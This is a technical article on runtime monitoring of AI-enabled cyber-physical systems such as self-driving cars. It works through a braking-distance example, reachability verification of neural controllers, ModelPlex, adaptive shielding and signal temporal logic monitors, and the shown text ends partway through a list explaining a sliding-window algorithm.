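# Runtime monitoring of AI-enabled cyber-physical systems

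## What a runtime monitor does and where it sits

A runtime monitor is a program or circuit that reads signals from a machine while it operates and outputs a verdict on its safety or an estimate of risk. These machines are cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on physical processes in a continuous loop. *Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feng, 2025) lists self-driving cars, medical devices, robots and networked city services as examples, all of which can injure people if they fail.

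Engineers have long tested cyber-physical systems before release and, where the mathematics allowed it, proved that they would stay within their limits. Machine learning makes both harder. A neural network learns its task from examples, so nobody has written down what it should do in every case. It can also give a wrong answer with high confidence, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. Tests sample only a small part of what the system will meet in operation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), therefore describes monitoring as an extension of testing into operation.

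### The control loop

Every cyber-physical system runs through the same cycle. Sensors measure something, such as the distance to an obstacle or a patient's blood sugar. The software uses the measurements to form a state estimate, its current best figures for quantities such as position and speed. A controller turns the estimate into a command, and actuators (brakes, a pump, rotors) carry it out. The physical process responds, the sensors measure the response, and the cycle repeats, usually many times a second. Because the steps form a loop, an error in one affects those that follow. For example, if the estimate puts an obstacle 5 m too far away, the system brakes late, which changes what the sensors measure next.

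Every software stage of this loop can include learned components. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes several in cars that carry passengers without a human driver. One network fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road. Another learned component predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectory. This last component is a learned controller, meaning a learned component that chooses or shapes the machine's actions. If a learned controller's parameters or policy keep changing during operation, it is an adaptive controller, and earlier tests were run on a different version of it.

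A system can be unsafe even when each part performs well on its own. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that information about uncertainty can get lost between stages. If a detector gives a 40% chance that a shape is a pedestrian but the planner receives only "no pedestrian", the planner will act as though the road were clear. They also want foundation models, the large general-purpose models now being built into these systems, to assist the controller rather than act as one. Waymo builds its automated driver around such a model and adds a separate check after it.

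### The braking example

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the car must stay at least 2 m away from it. Full braking decelerates the car at 8 m/s² and starts 0.3 s after the gap is measured. What is the smallest measured gap at which the car can still stop in time?

During the 0.3 s the car holds its speed and covers 20 × 0.3 = 6 m. Stopping from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes v²/(2a), which here comes to 400/16 = 25 m. The required 2 m must be left over at the end:

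2 + 6 + 25 = 33 m

A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes on a measurement of 33 m stops 2 m short of the obstacle, which just meets the requirement. If it brakes on a measurement of 32 m, it stops 1 m short and breaks the requirement, even if the brakes work properly. At a speed of v m/s, the shortest measurement on which the car can brake and still meet the requirement is 2 + 0.3v + v²/16 metres, which is about 11 m at 10 m/s and 67 m at 30 m/s.

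The same figure follows from a formula that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua derived at the driver-assistance company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It gives the distance a car must keep from the vehicle in front if that vehicle may brake hard at any moment. With a stationary vehicle in front and no acceleration during the response time, the result is 31 m, to which the example adds its 2 m. The general version also accounts for the rear car speeding up before it brakes, which is a reasonable worry with a learned controller. If the controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the 0.3 s, the car reaches 20.9 m/s and the limit grows to 35.4 m.

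The delay is also questionable. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a total delay of 500 ms for a remotely driven vehicle, with nearly 400 ms coming from the camera and the vehicle's actuation. A self-driving car needs no radio link or remote screen, but it does need a camera and actuators. With a delay of 0.4 s, the limit would be 35 m. The 2 m gap, however, has a legal counterpart. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, in the copy hosted by Lexploria, sets a minimum following distance that increases with speed, reaching 26.7 m at 60 km/h, and is never less than 2 m.

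### Traces, verdicts and alarms

A trace is the time-ordered record of signals from one execution. For the car, it might list gap, speed and brake command every few hundredths of a second. The requirement that the gap never drop below 2 m is a safety property, meaning a requirement that something bad never happens. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives the exact definition, which is that every execution that violates a safety property has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For example, once the true gap has been 1.9 m, nothing the car does later can undo the violation.

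The safe set consists of the states in which the property holds. Here, those are all combinations of gap and speed in which the gap is at least 2 m. A car 20 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s is in the safe set but cannot brake hard enough to stay there. A state is recoverable if a backup controller, in this case full braking, can still keep the system in the safe set. The car's recoverable states are those in which the gap is at least the 33 m limit, adjusted for speed. A monitor that checked only the safe set would not raise an alarm until the gap fell to 2 m, a tenth of a second before impact.

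A monitor's output is called its verdict, which in Bollig's account is true, false, or inconclusive. No later observation can overturn a verdict of true or false. For a requirement that something never happen, the monitor can't return "true" while the car is still driving unless it contains a model that rules out future violations. It can only return "false" or stay inconclusive, so an hour without an alarm doesn't confirm that the car is safe. Many monitors for physical machines output a number instead, such as the distance left before the limit or the probability of a violation.

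How early the monitor can return "false" also depends on the model. Without a model, it has to wait until the gap falls below 2 m. With the braking figures above, it can return "false" at 32 m, provided that the car cannot steer round the obstacle and no braking command is already under way, because every possible continuation then breaks the requirement. This verdict is of little use to the passengers, because no intervention can then prevent the violation. An alarm meant to prevent harm has to come while a safe continuation still exists, so it may turn out to have been unnecessary.

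A false alarm is one raised when the system would have stayed safe without intervention. For example, if the monitor brakes at 45 m when the learned controller would have braked safely at 40 m, it jolts the passengers unnecessarily. Nobody can observe a false alarm directly, because once the monitor intervenes, there is no record of what the car would have done otherwise. Ferreira and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to run the same scenarios in a simulator with and without the monitor.

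A missed hazard is an unsafe situation for which the monitor raises no alarm, or raises it too late to act. Warning time is the time between an alarm and the violation it predicts. If a car approaches an obstacle at a steady 20 m/s and the violation occurs when the gap shrinks to 2 m, an alarm at 33 m gives 1.55 s of warning and an alarm at 25 m gives 1.15 s. The alarm at 25 m counts as a missed hazard because the car cannot stop in time. It travels 6 m before the brakes act, then needs 25 m to stop but has only 19 m left, and hits the obstacle at nearly 10 m/s.

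Researchers who test monitors for neural networks commonly report how many valid inputs the monitor rejected and how many invalid ones it let through. These error rates can differ widely from the rates for hazards, because not every wrong prediction creates a hazard. Ferreira and colleagues note that a network that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may not change the car's behaviour at all, while one that overlooks a pedestrian may kill someone. A low error rate for predictions is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of a low rate for hazards.

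### Four places to watch

A monitor can read a learned component's inputs, its internals, its outputs, or the physical state of the machine. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) is a survey organised around the first three. Monitoring the physical state is the oldest approach and the easiest to understand. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile robot in a factory that must not collide with people. A laser measures the distance to the nearest object, and the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance. The 33 m rule works the same way.

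A monitor that relies only on a laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. An emergency braking system needs that distinction because it should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A car that stopped for every object would be safe but nearly useless. Raw camera pixels do not help either, because no simple rule identifies a pedestrian from pixel values. Only the learned component supplies that information, so its output needs to be checked.

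A monitor can check a network's inputs without access to the network itself. It compares the statistics of the incoming image with those of normal images and flags problems such as water droplets on the lens. Ferreira and colleagues judge that traditional versions of this method detect sensor defects and changes in weather or lighting well but miss subtler novelties, such as a kind of object absent from the training data. The method also does not account for which inputs the particular network handles poorly. A monitor inside the network reads the activations, the values that the hidden layers compute on the way to an answer, and compares them with values recorded during training. Activations carry more information, but researchers have not agreed on which layer to read, and results vary across datasets.

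A monitor can check the outputs that the rest of the machine acts on. It can test them for consistency over time, since a pedestrian should not appear, vanish and reappear in successive video frames, and it can test a planned movement before the actuators receive it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a deployed monitor of this kind, a separate onboard layer that checks every trajectory the learned driver proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision. This layer is itself AI-based, whereas designers used to keep monitors simple so that they could rely on them. The article gives no figures for how often the layer rejects a plan or lets a bad one pass.

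The design of the learned system determines which of these places are available to a monitor. Waymo's model outputs explicit objects and road features alongside its internal numbers, and the company says it chose this design partly to allow safety validation during driving. A single network that turns pixels into steering commands has no such intermediate stage to check. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, warns of the risks in competitors' growing reliance on such systems. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but a monitor with fewer intermediate signals does have to rely more on the raw inputs, the final command and the physical state.

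The source of a signal matters as much as its place in the loop. The 33 m rule depends on an accurate measurement of the gap. If the monitor takes that measurement from the same network that has just failed to detect the obstacle, it has nothing to compare with the limit and raises no alarm. A separate radar would avoid this particular failure. Some of the monitors that Ferreira and colleagues survey also use a separate sensor, checking a camera network's output against lidar points or a second camera.

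### Logging, warning and intervening

The least intrusive thing a monitor can do with its verdict is log it. Logging doesn't protect anyone in the moment, but developers can later label the flagged situations and retrain the network on them. A verdict is just as useful for this purpose if it arrives late, and a false alarm uses little more than storage and someone's attention.

A warning goes to a person or to another program. Feng gives the example of a monitor that predicts low blood sugar in a diabetic patient so that the insulin dose can be changed beforehand. But people need time to respond. In the braking example, each second a driver takes to react adds 20 m to the stopping distance, so a driver who needs one second must be warned at 53 m instead of 33 m. The learned controller may well have been about to brake within those extra 20 m anyway. Ferreira and colleagues consider it hazardous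 to hand control to a human driver when the situation calls for a fast reaction.

A monitor that intervenes acts without waiting for a person. It blocks a command, triggers emergency braking or passes control to a simpler backup controller. Intervention makes the best use of a short warning time, but it also makes false alarms most harmful, because the intervention can itself be dangerous. For example, a car that brakes to a standstill on a motorway may be hit from behind.

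### Origins

Engineers were looking for faults in running machines well before the term "runtime verification" was in use. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) already covered filters that respond to particular failures and statistical tests on the differences between predicted and measured signals. In *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984) explained that all such methods rely on redundancy, meaning known relations among the measured variables. In the car, the wheel speed and the rate at which the radar gap shrinks should agree as long as the obstacle stands still. If they do not, a sensor has failed or the obstacle is moving. Chow and colleagues also recognized that detection can be no more reliable than these relations, which come from an imperfect model.

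Computer scientists came to monitoring through software. Havelund and Roşu (2001), in *Monitoring Java Programs with Java PathExplorer*, presented a tool that inserts instructions into a compiled program so that it sends out events for checking as it runs. They built it for testing but saw a possible use in monitoring safety-critical systems in operation. A workshop founded the same year gave the field of runtime verification its name and became a yearly conference in 2010, according to *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), the report of a European research network. Both traditions relied on someone being able to write down correct behaviour as an equation or a rule. Nobody can do this for a network that recognises pedestrians, so researchers used the training data instead. *Outside the Box* (2019) describes an early monitor of this type, which is built by running the finished network on labelled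 examples and recording the values in a chosen layer for those it classifies correctly. The monitor uses that record as its reference for normal operation.

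## What can be proved before deployment and what is left to check in operation

The 33 m rule guards against a learned controller that brakes too late. For small neural controllers, engineers can now prove before deployment that the controller always brakes in time in a mathematical model of the car. Such a proof doesn't by itself make the rule unnecessary, because someone still has to check that the real car behaves like the model.

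### Computing every reachable state

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of starting states at once, whereas a simulation follows one at a time. Suppose the car starts with a gap between 60 and 61 m and a speed between 19 and 20 m/s. The analysis first bounds every command the network could give for inputs in that range. It then applies the equations of motion to these states and commands to find the set of states possible one control period later, and repeats both steps from that set. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the modelled car cannot become unsafe within the time analysed.

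Exact sets of reachable states soon become too complicated to store, so verification tools enclose them in simpler, slightly larger shapes. If the network does not brake in the first 0.1 s, the gap shrinks by between 1.9 and 2 m. The smallest box around the result contains gaps from 58 to 59.1 m and speeds from 19 to 20 m/s. This box includes a car at 58 m travelling at 19 m/s, although no starting state leads there. The enclosure still contains every reachable state, so a verdict of "safe" remains valid. But the excess grows with each step, and eventually the enclosure may include unsafe states that the model never reaches. The tool then returns "unknown", or splits the starting set into smaller pieces and tries again. A single simulated run that ends in an unsafe state refutes the property.

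### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare their verification tools in two yearly competitions. In VNN-COMP, which covers networks in isolation, tools must determine whether a network's outputs stay within given limits for a given range of inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,373 problems in the main track. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving that the limits hold in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. The largest network in the set, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters.

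The networks closest to control are far smaller. ACAS Xu uses 45 networks to advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, and each has about 13,000 parameters. Verifying their properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per property.

The properties verified for the larger image networks are also narrow. One benchmark tests whether a classifier gives the same label when an indoor robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Proving this falls far short of proving that a car recognises pedestrians.

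Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. They counted none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which solved 3,108 problems. Two researchers created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Rounding is another problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision. The verifier's result can therefore differ from the network's actual behavior close to the edge of a property.

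The other competition, a category of ARCH-COMP, covers the whole loop of controller and machine. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools applied to 12 benchmarks. The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. In the benchmark most like the braking example, a car follows another at about 30 m/s, and the car in front starts to brake at about 2 m/s². All four tools proved that the gap stays large enough for the next 5 s, each in at most 4 s of computing.

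The tools differed more on harder problems. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the drone reaches its target height and stays there, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers narrowed the ranges of starting positions and velocities by a factor of 100. No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem in which the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target.

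Verifying a neural network in a closed loop with the system it controls is harder because the enclosure of the system's possible states must be passed through the network at every control step. In a benchmark where a cart balances a pole, the controller acts every 0.02 s, so a proof covering 10 s requires 500 passes through the network. Only CORA verified this benchmark, and only with the starting ranges cut to 40% of their original width.

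The verdict can also depend on a seemingly minor modelling choice. In a single-pendulum benchmark, three tools assumed that the controller updates its command every 0.05 s, and they verified the controller. The fourth assumed continuous updates and found a violation. The network and the pendulum were the same, and each verdict is correct for its own model.

### A proof about a model and a check on a machine

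The difference between a proof and a monitor is easiest to see in logical form. Let M be the set of all executions of the model that begin in the permitted starting states, and let S be the safe set. A proof establishes that

for every execution σ in M and every time t, the state σ(t) lies in S.

In the competition benchmarks, t runs only up to a time limit. A monitor that checks the safe set directly establishes something about the real machine's trace τ:

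for every time t up to now, the state τ(t) lies in S.

The proof covers the future but does not mention the real machine, while the monitor observes the real machine but covers only its past.

| | Proof before deployment | Monitor in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All executions of the model from the permitted starting states | One execution of the real system, up to now |
| Assumptions | The equations, delays and starting states match reality, and the verifier is correct | The sensors deliver correct values for every signal the property needs |
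| Timing | The result arrives before anyone is at risk | The result arrives during operation, perhaps too late to act |
| Cost | Up to hours of computing, often with expert work, and again after relevant changes | A small computation in every control cycle |
| A positive result means | The model cannot become unsafe within the time covered | No violation has occurred so far |

The car-following proof can be correct and still fail to protect anyone. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² instead of the assumed 2, the theorem is still true but no longer applies, and this goes undetected unless a component on board compares the assumption with measurements. A monitor that checks only the gap does not need this assumption, but it reacts too late. Applying the proof to the real car requires the further premise that the car's actual behavior, τ, belongs to M, the set of behaviors the model allows.

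### ModelPlex: checking that the proof applies

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof covers a physical machine only to the extent that the model describes the machine adequately. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published ModelPlex in 2016 to check during operation whether the model is adequate. ModelPlex uses a verified model to derive the conditions that measurements must meet for the proof to apply.

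The method starts with a model that separates the controller's choices from the physics. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain it with a train that must stop before a certain point. Their model also fits the braking car if that point lies 2 m before the obstacle. Let d be the distance left to the point and v the speed. The controller decides at least every T seconds whether to brake at B or accelerate at A. The model always permits braking, but permits acceleration only if

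vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ d.

The first two terms are the distance covered while accelerating for T seconds, and the third is the distance needed to stop afterwards. With A = 3 m/s², B = 8 m/s², T = 0.3 s and v = 20 m/s, the left side is 33.4 m. Adding the 2 m gives a minimum gap of 35.4 m, the same limit the Mobileye formula gave for a controller that might accelerate before braking.

The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that every control cycle preserves. Here the invariant is v²/(2B) ≤ d, meaning that the car can still stop in time if it brakes now. Braking preserves it because the stopping distance shrinks by as much as the car travels. Accelerating preserves it because the model permits acceleration only when enough distance will remain afterwards. If the invariant holds at the start, it holds after any number of cycles, so the proof needs no time limit. The proof also doesn't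 have to analyze a neural network, because the model allows any sequence of choices that meets the condition on acceleration, whatever produces them.

ModelPlex then converts the model into arithmetic conditions on measured values and proves that the conversion is correct. The monitor uses one condition to check, before the controller's command reaches the actuators, that the command is either braking or an acceleration that the inequality permits. It uses the other to check that the states before and after a step fit the equations of motion. For example, if the car brakes at 8 m/s² for 0.1 s from 20 m/s, its speed must fall to 19.2 m/s and it must travel 1.96 m.

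During operation, the monitor only has to insert the current measurements. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of a safety model for self-driving cars, explains why this is enough. The proof shows that every state the model can reach from a permitted starting state is safe. The monitor confirms that the model can reach the new measured state from the previous one, so the new state is also safe and nobody has to repeat the proof.

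If the speed after 0.1 s of full braking is 19.5 m/s instead of 19.2, the car is decelerating at only 5 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, and the proof no longer applies. The monitor can report this while the gap is still tens of metres, when a monitor that checked only the gap would not raise an alarm.

The monitor can stop a forbidden command before it takes effect, but it can detect a departure from the modelled physics only through its consequences. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) treats such a departure as recoverable, provided a fallback intervenes as soon as it begins. Even an immediate alarm may not help if the fallback is full braking and the brakes have failed.

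The model also has to allow a range for measurement error, because no real sensor reads exactly 19.2 m/s every time. A range that is too wide lets real deviations pass unnoticed, and one that is too narrow causes false alarms.

### Adaptive shielding: tightening a verified envelope

A model with fixed numbers must use values for the weakest brakes and the steepest slope the machine may ever meet, so the resulting monitor is safe but interferes constantly. Feng and colleagues instead leave the uncertain quantities as symbols in the proof and estimate them during operation. They call the result an adaptive shield. A shield is a monitor that replaces rejected commands with safe ones.

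In one of their train models, a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ. The number θ describes how strongly the train responds to commands, and φ is a constant disturbance. The shield knows neither value, only a lower and an upper bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. It uses the two upper bounds to work out how quickly the train could gain speed if it accelerates. The deceleration it can count on at full braking is

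(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ).

Suppose the car has B = 8 m/s², and that θ is initially known to be at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.6 m/s². The guaranteed deceleration is then 5 m/s², so stopping from 20 m/s takes at most 40 m. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ at most 0.1 m/s², the guaranteed deceleration rises to 7.5 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 26.7 m. The controller can then drive closer before the shield intervenes. Nobody has to redo the proof, because it holds for all bounds that satisfy its conditions. One of these conditions is that tighter bounds never turn a permitted state into a forbidden one.

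The bounds come from noisy measurements, so each has some chance of being wrong. Suppose the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and each bound is allowed a one-in-a-million chance of error. The upper bound on φ must then be 2.4 m/s² above a single measurement, but only 0.48 m/s² above the average of 25 independent ones. The shield deducts each bound's chance of error from a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designers accept. Once the budget is used up, the shield stops updating the bounds, and the guarantee continues to hold.

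A learned policy may choose which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use, but only without access to the measured values. Otherwise, it could select readings that overstate how well the brakes work. For a related reason, the shield cannot reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

Feng and colleagues prove that with a budget of ε, every state in an execution is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The theorem requires the real motion to follow the modelled equations for some value of the unknown parameters, and the noise to follow the assumed distribution. It holds for any controller, including one that is still learning.

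The shielding method was tested in simulation on trains, a robot looking for a bridge in the dark, and aircraft avoiding a collision. In the aircraft case, controllers without a shield caused an average of 987 crashes during training and 25 in later tests. Controllers with a shield caused no crashes in any of the experiments. The simulators satisfied the theorem's assumptions, so this result confirms that the software behaves as the theorem predicts but is weak evidence about real aircraft.

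The aircraft controller scored 6.7 without a shield, 4.5 with a fixed shield, and 6.6 with an adaptive shield that learned its parameters. In every experiment, learning the parameters recovered at least half of the performance lost with the fixed shield. The adaptive shield requires expert work before deployment. The case studies required 32 proofs, of which software completed 27 with at most trivial help, and an experienced user could finish each of the other five in under an hour.

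### What survives an update to the controller

A reachability proof applies to one set of network weights. If developers retrain the controller, the proof does not cover the new version, even if the two behave almost identically in tests. If the controller adapts during operation, the proof stops applying at the first change unless the system repeats the analysis as it runs.

The time needed for a new proof is hard to predict. Sasaki and colleagues include two controllers for a robot that has to drive round an obstacle to a goal. Both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but the developers trained one in the usual way and the other on sets of inputs to make it more robust. CORA took 412 s to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 s to verify the robust one, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. A routine update could therefore make a controller unverifiable without making it unsafe.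 Developers who expect frequent updates have good reason to train for easy verification from the start.

The guarantees of ModelPlex and adaptive shielding still hold when the network's weights change, because their proofs don't refer to the weights, but other changes in an update can invalidate them. If the new network is larger and the car needs 0.4 s instead of 0.3 s per decision, the minimum gap at 20 m/s rises from 35.4 to 38.3 m with the figures used above. A monitor that still uses the old limit then permits acceleration that the proof does not cover. The general inequality remains valid, so engineers only have to insert the new T. New tyres or a heavier load require a new value of B or new bounds on θ and φ. If a change makes the equations wrong, for example because the brakes now respond with a lag that the model omits, engineers have to prove the invariant again.

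Updates to perception fall between these cases. Zheng and colleagues propose giving each component a contract that lists what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. A perception network might guarantee that its measured gap is never wrong by more than 1 m in daylight. If developers can show that a new network meets the old contract, and that its outputs still mean the same thing to the components that use them, they do not have to verify the whole system again. The hardest part still remains, because the guarantee for a perception network usually rests on test data, and developers have to collect new evidence for the new version. Statistical tests of a certificate already in use can supply some of this evidence during operation.

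### Verified properties that a monitor cannot check

A property proved before deployment can't always be turned into a monitor. Zheng and colleagues explain in their research agenda of October 2026, which reports no experiments of its own, that some properties depend on physical quantities that no sensor measures. For example, a car can estimate the grip between tyre and road only from its effects, and has little information about it before braking.

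Other properties depend on the system's future behavior. One ARCH-COMP benchmark requires a vehicle to reach a target region within 10 s, and in simulations it arrives just before the deadline. The proof establishes before deployment that the vehicle will arrive in time, whereas a monitor that reads only the current position would have to wait almost the full 10 s to determine whether it does.

A third group of properties takes too long to check during operation. Many VNN-COMP problems ask whether small changes to an image could alter a network's answer. A camera delivers only one version of each image, so the monitor can't observe how the network would answer the others and would have to run a verifier on every frame. For one set of image classifiers, the competition allows 100 s per image. A car at 20 m/s covers 2 km in that time.

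Zheng and colleagues therefore want designers to state, for each monitor, which variables it can observe, how much history it keeps, how it represents uncertainty, and under what conditions its alarms are reliable. They also distinguish a monitor's logic, which designers can derive from a proof, from its numerical thresholds, which often come from tests. For the braking car, a proof can supply the formula for the minimum gap. Engineers need track tests to determine how far measured deceleration may fall below 8 m/s² before the monitor should raise an alarm, and building that threshold into a verified monitor does not guarantee that it is right.

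## Checking a written safety requirement against live signals

Most safety requirements start as sentences, such as "the car must stay at least 2 m from the obstacle". Before a monitor can check such a sentence, somebody has to translate it into a formula with an exact meaning. A program can then generate the monitor from the formula. The translation determines what the monitor detects and how early.

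### From a sentence to a formula

Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004, and engineers now use it widely for requirements on physical machines. Its simplest formulas are conditions on the signals at one moment, for example gap ≥ 2. "Not", "and" and "or" combine these conditions, and three temporal operators determine when they have to hold:

- always[0,2] (gap ≥ 2) requires a gap of at least 2 m at every moment of the next 2 s.
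- eventually[0,3] (speed ≤ 1) requires the speed to be at most 1 m/s at some moment in the next 3 s.
- (brake ≥ 50) until[0,3] (speed ≤ 1) requires the speed to fall to 1 m/s within 3 s, and the brake command to stay at 50% or more until it does.

Research papers usually write □, ◇ and U for the three operators. One operator can also contain another. Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *mstlo*, which presents a monitoring tool of the same name, give the example of a temperature T. Whenever T exceeds 100 degrees in the next 100 minutes, it must return below 90 degrees within 5 minutes. As a formula, with the arrow meaning "if … then", this becomes

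always[0,100] (T > 100 → eventually[0,5] (T < 90)).

The formula is stricter than the sentence in some ways and more lenient in others. For example, a one-second dip to 89 degrees satisfies it, even if T then climbs straight back to 110. If the engineers meant that T must stay low for 10 minutes, they have to replace the inner part with eventually[0,5] (always[0,10] (T < 90)).

### Robustness

A true-or-false verdict is the same for a gap of 2.1 m and a gap of 200 m. STL therefore also defines a numerical value, called robustness, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) gives the rules for computing robustness. In the table, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of formula φ at time t.

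| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f > 0 | the value of f at time t |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | the maximum, over t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ between t and t′ |

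The robustness of an "always" formula is a minimum over time because the condition must hold at every moment, while the robustness of an "eventually" formula is a maximum because the condition needs to hold only once. For "φ until ψ", the rule considers every moment at which the switch from φ to ψ could occur and takes the highest robustness.

Suppose a car brakes fully from 20 m/s, so that its speed at one-second intervals is 20, 12, 4 and 0 m/s. The condition speed ≤ 1 has margins of −19, −11, −3 and 1, and the condition brake ≥ 50 has a margin of 50 throughout. The "until" formula above then has a robustness of 1, which it reaches after 3 s. This number depends on the units, and with the speeds in km/h the same trace would have a robustness of 3.6. Robustness values from different requirements are therefore comparable only after scaling.

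In the braking example, the requirement that the gap stay at or above 2 m for the next 2 s is written always[0,2] (gap − 2 ≥ 0). Suppose the car holds 20 m/s from a gap of 40 m, and the monitor samples the gap every 0.5 s. The readings are 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 m, so the margins (gap − 2) are 38, 28, 18, 8 and −2 m. The formula's robustness is the smallest margin, −2 m. The monitor can confirm the violation only at 2 s, when the car touches the obstacle. The gap had already fallen below 2 m at 1.9 s, between two samples, and the car had passed the 33 m limit for safe braking at 0.35 s.

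A more useful formula compares the gap with the braking limit, 2 + 0.3v + v²/16, instead of with 2 m. At 20 m/s the margin is then 7 m at the first sample and −3 m at the second. The alarm comes 1.5 s earlier, but the gap has already shrunk to 30 m and the car will still hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. The car covers 10 m between samples, so the engineers have to raise the limit to 43 m or sample more often. With a sample every 0.05 s, a limit of 34 m is enough.

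### Verdicts before the window ends

After 0.5 s, the monitor has only two of the five samples that the 2 m requirement needs. For unfinished traces, Deshmukh and colleagues compute the lowest and highest robustness that any continuation could produce. Each sample that has arrived contributes its actual margin, and each missing sample contributes the full range of values the signal could take. The gap cannot fall below 0 m, so the margin cannot fall below −2 m.

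| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Lower bound on robustness | Upper bound on robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | −2 | 38 | unknown |
| 0.5 | 30 | −2 | 28 | unknown |
| 1.0 | 20 | −2 | 18 | unknown |
| 1.5 | 10 | −2 | 8 | unknown |
| 2.0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | false |

The verdict becomes false when the upper bound is negative and true when the lower bound is positive. The lower bound stays at −2 until the last sample because the formula allows the gap to drop to 0 within half a second. Even with the obstacle 150 m away, the monitor would need the full 2 s to return "true". A model of how fast the gap can shrink would narrow the bounds, and forecasting methods use such models.

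The tool by Thomsen and colleagues can compute these bounds, wait for the whole window, or return true or false as soon as one is certain. Suppose that in the temperature example T rises above 100 degrees at minute 10 and stays there. A monitor that waits for the whole window needs data up to minute 105, because the last 5-minute deadline starts at minute 100. A monitor that reports early returns "false" at minute 15 and no sooner, because until then T could still drop below 90 in time.

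If a requirement allows a recovery period, the monitor cannot raise an alarm until that period ends. Thomsen and colleagues tested their tool on a simulated incubator whose temperature must recover within 360 s if it falls below a minimum. They simulated someone opening the lid, and the monitor correctly detected the violation. But the requirement tolerates a drop of any depth for 360 s, so the alarm cannot come sooner, however cold the incubator gets.

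Past-time STL avoids unfinished windows because "always" covers the last 2 s instead of the next 2 s. Every sample the formula needs has already arrived. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, prefer this version for online monitoring because it requires no knowledge of the future. However, it gives no extra warning. In the braking example, the past-time formula also turns false at 2 s.

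### Updating the verdict with each sample

The algorithm by Deshmukh and colleagues avoids evaluating the whole formula again after every sample, which would repeat most of the work. It stores the formula as a tree, with the conditions on signals at the bottom and the outermost operator at the top. Each node keeps bounds for the times that the node above it uses. When the temperature reading for minute 7 arrives, the monitor first updates the conditions T > 100 and T < 90 for that minute. It then updates "eventually" for starting times from minute 2 to minute 7, whose 5-minute windows include the new reading, and finally updates "always".

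Both temporal operators need a minimum or maximum over a moving window. The algorithm finds it with a method by Daniel Lemire that stores only the values that could still matter. Suppose the window covers three samples and the margins arrive in the order 8, 5, 9, 6, 7:

1. When 5 arrives, the monitor deletes 8, because 5 is smaller and will stay in the window longer.
2. When 9 arrives, the monitor keeps it, because 9 could become the minimum after 5 has left the window.
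3. When 6 arrives, the monitor deletes 9 and keeps 5 and 6.
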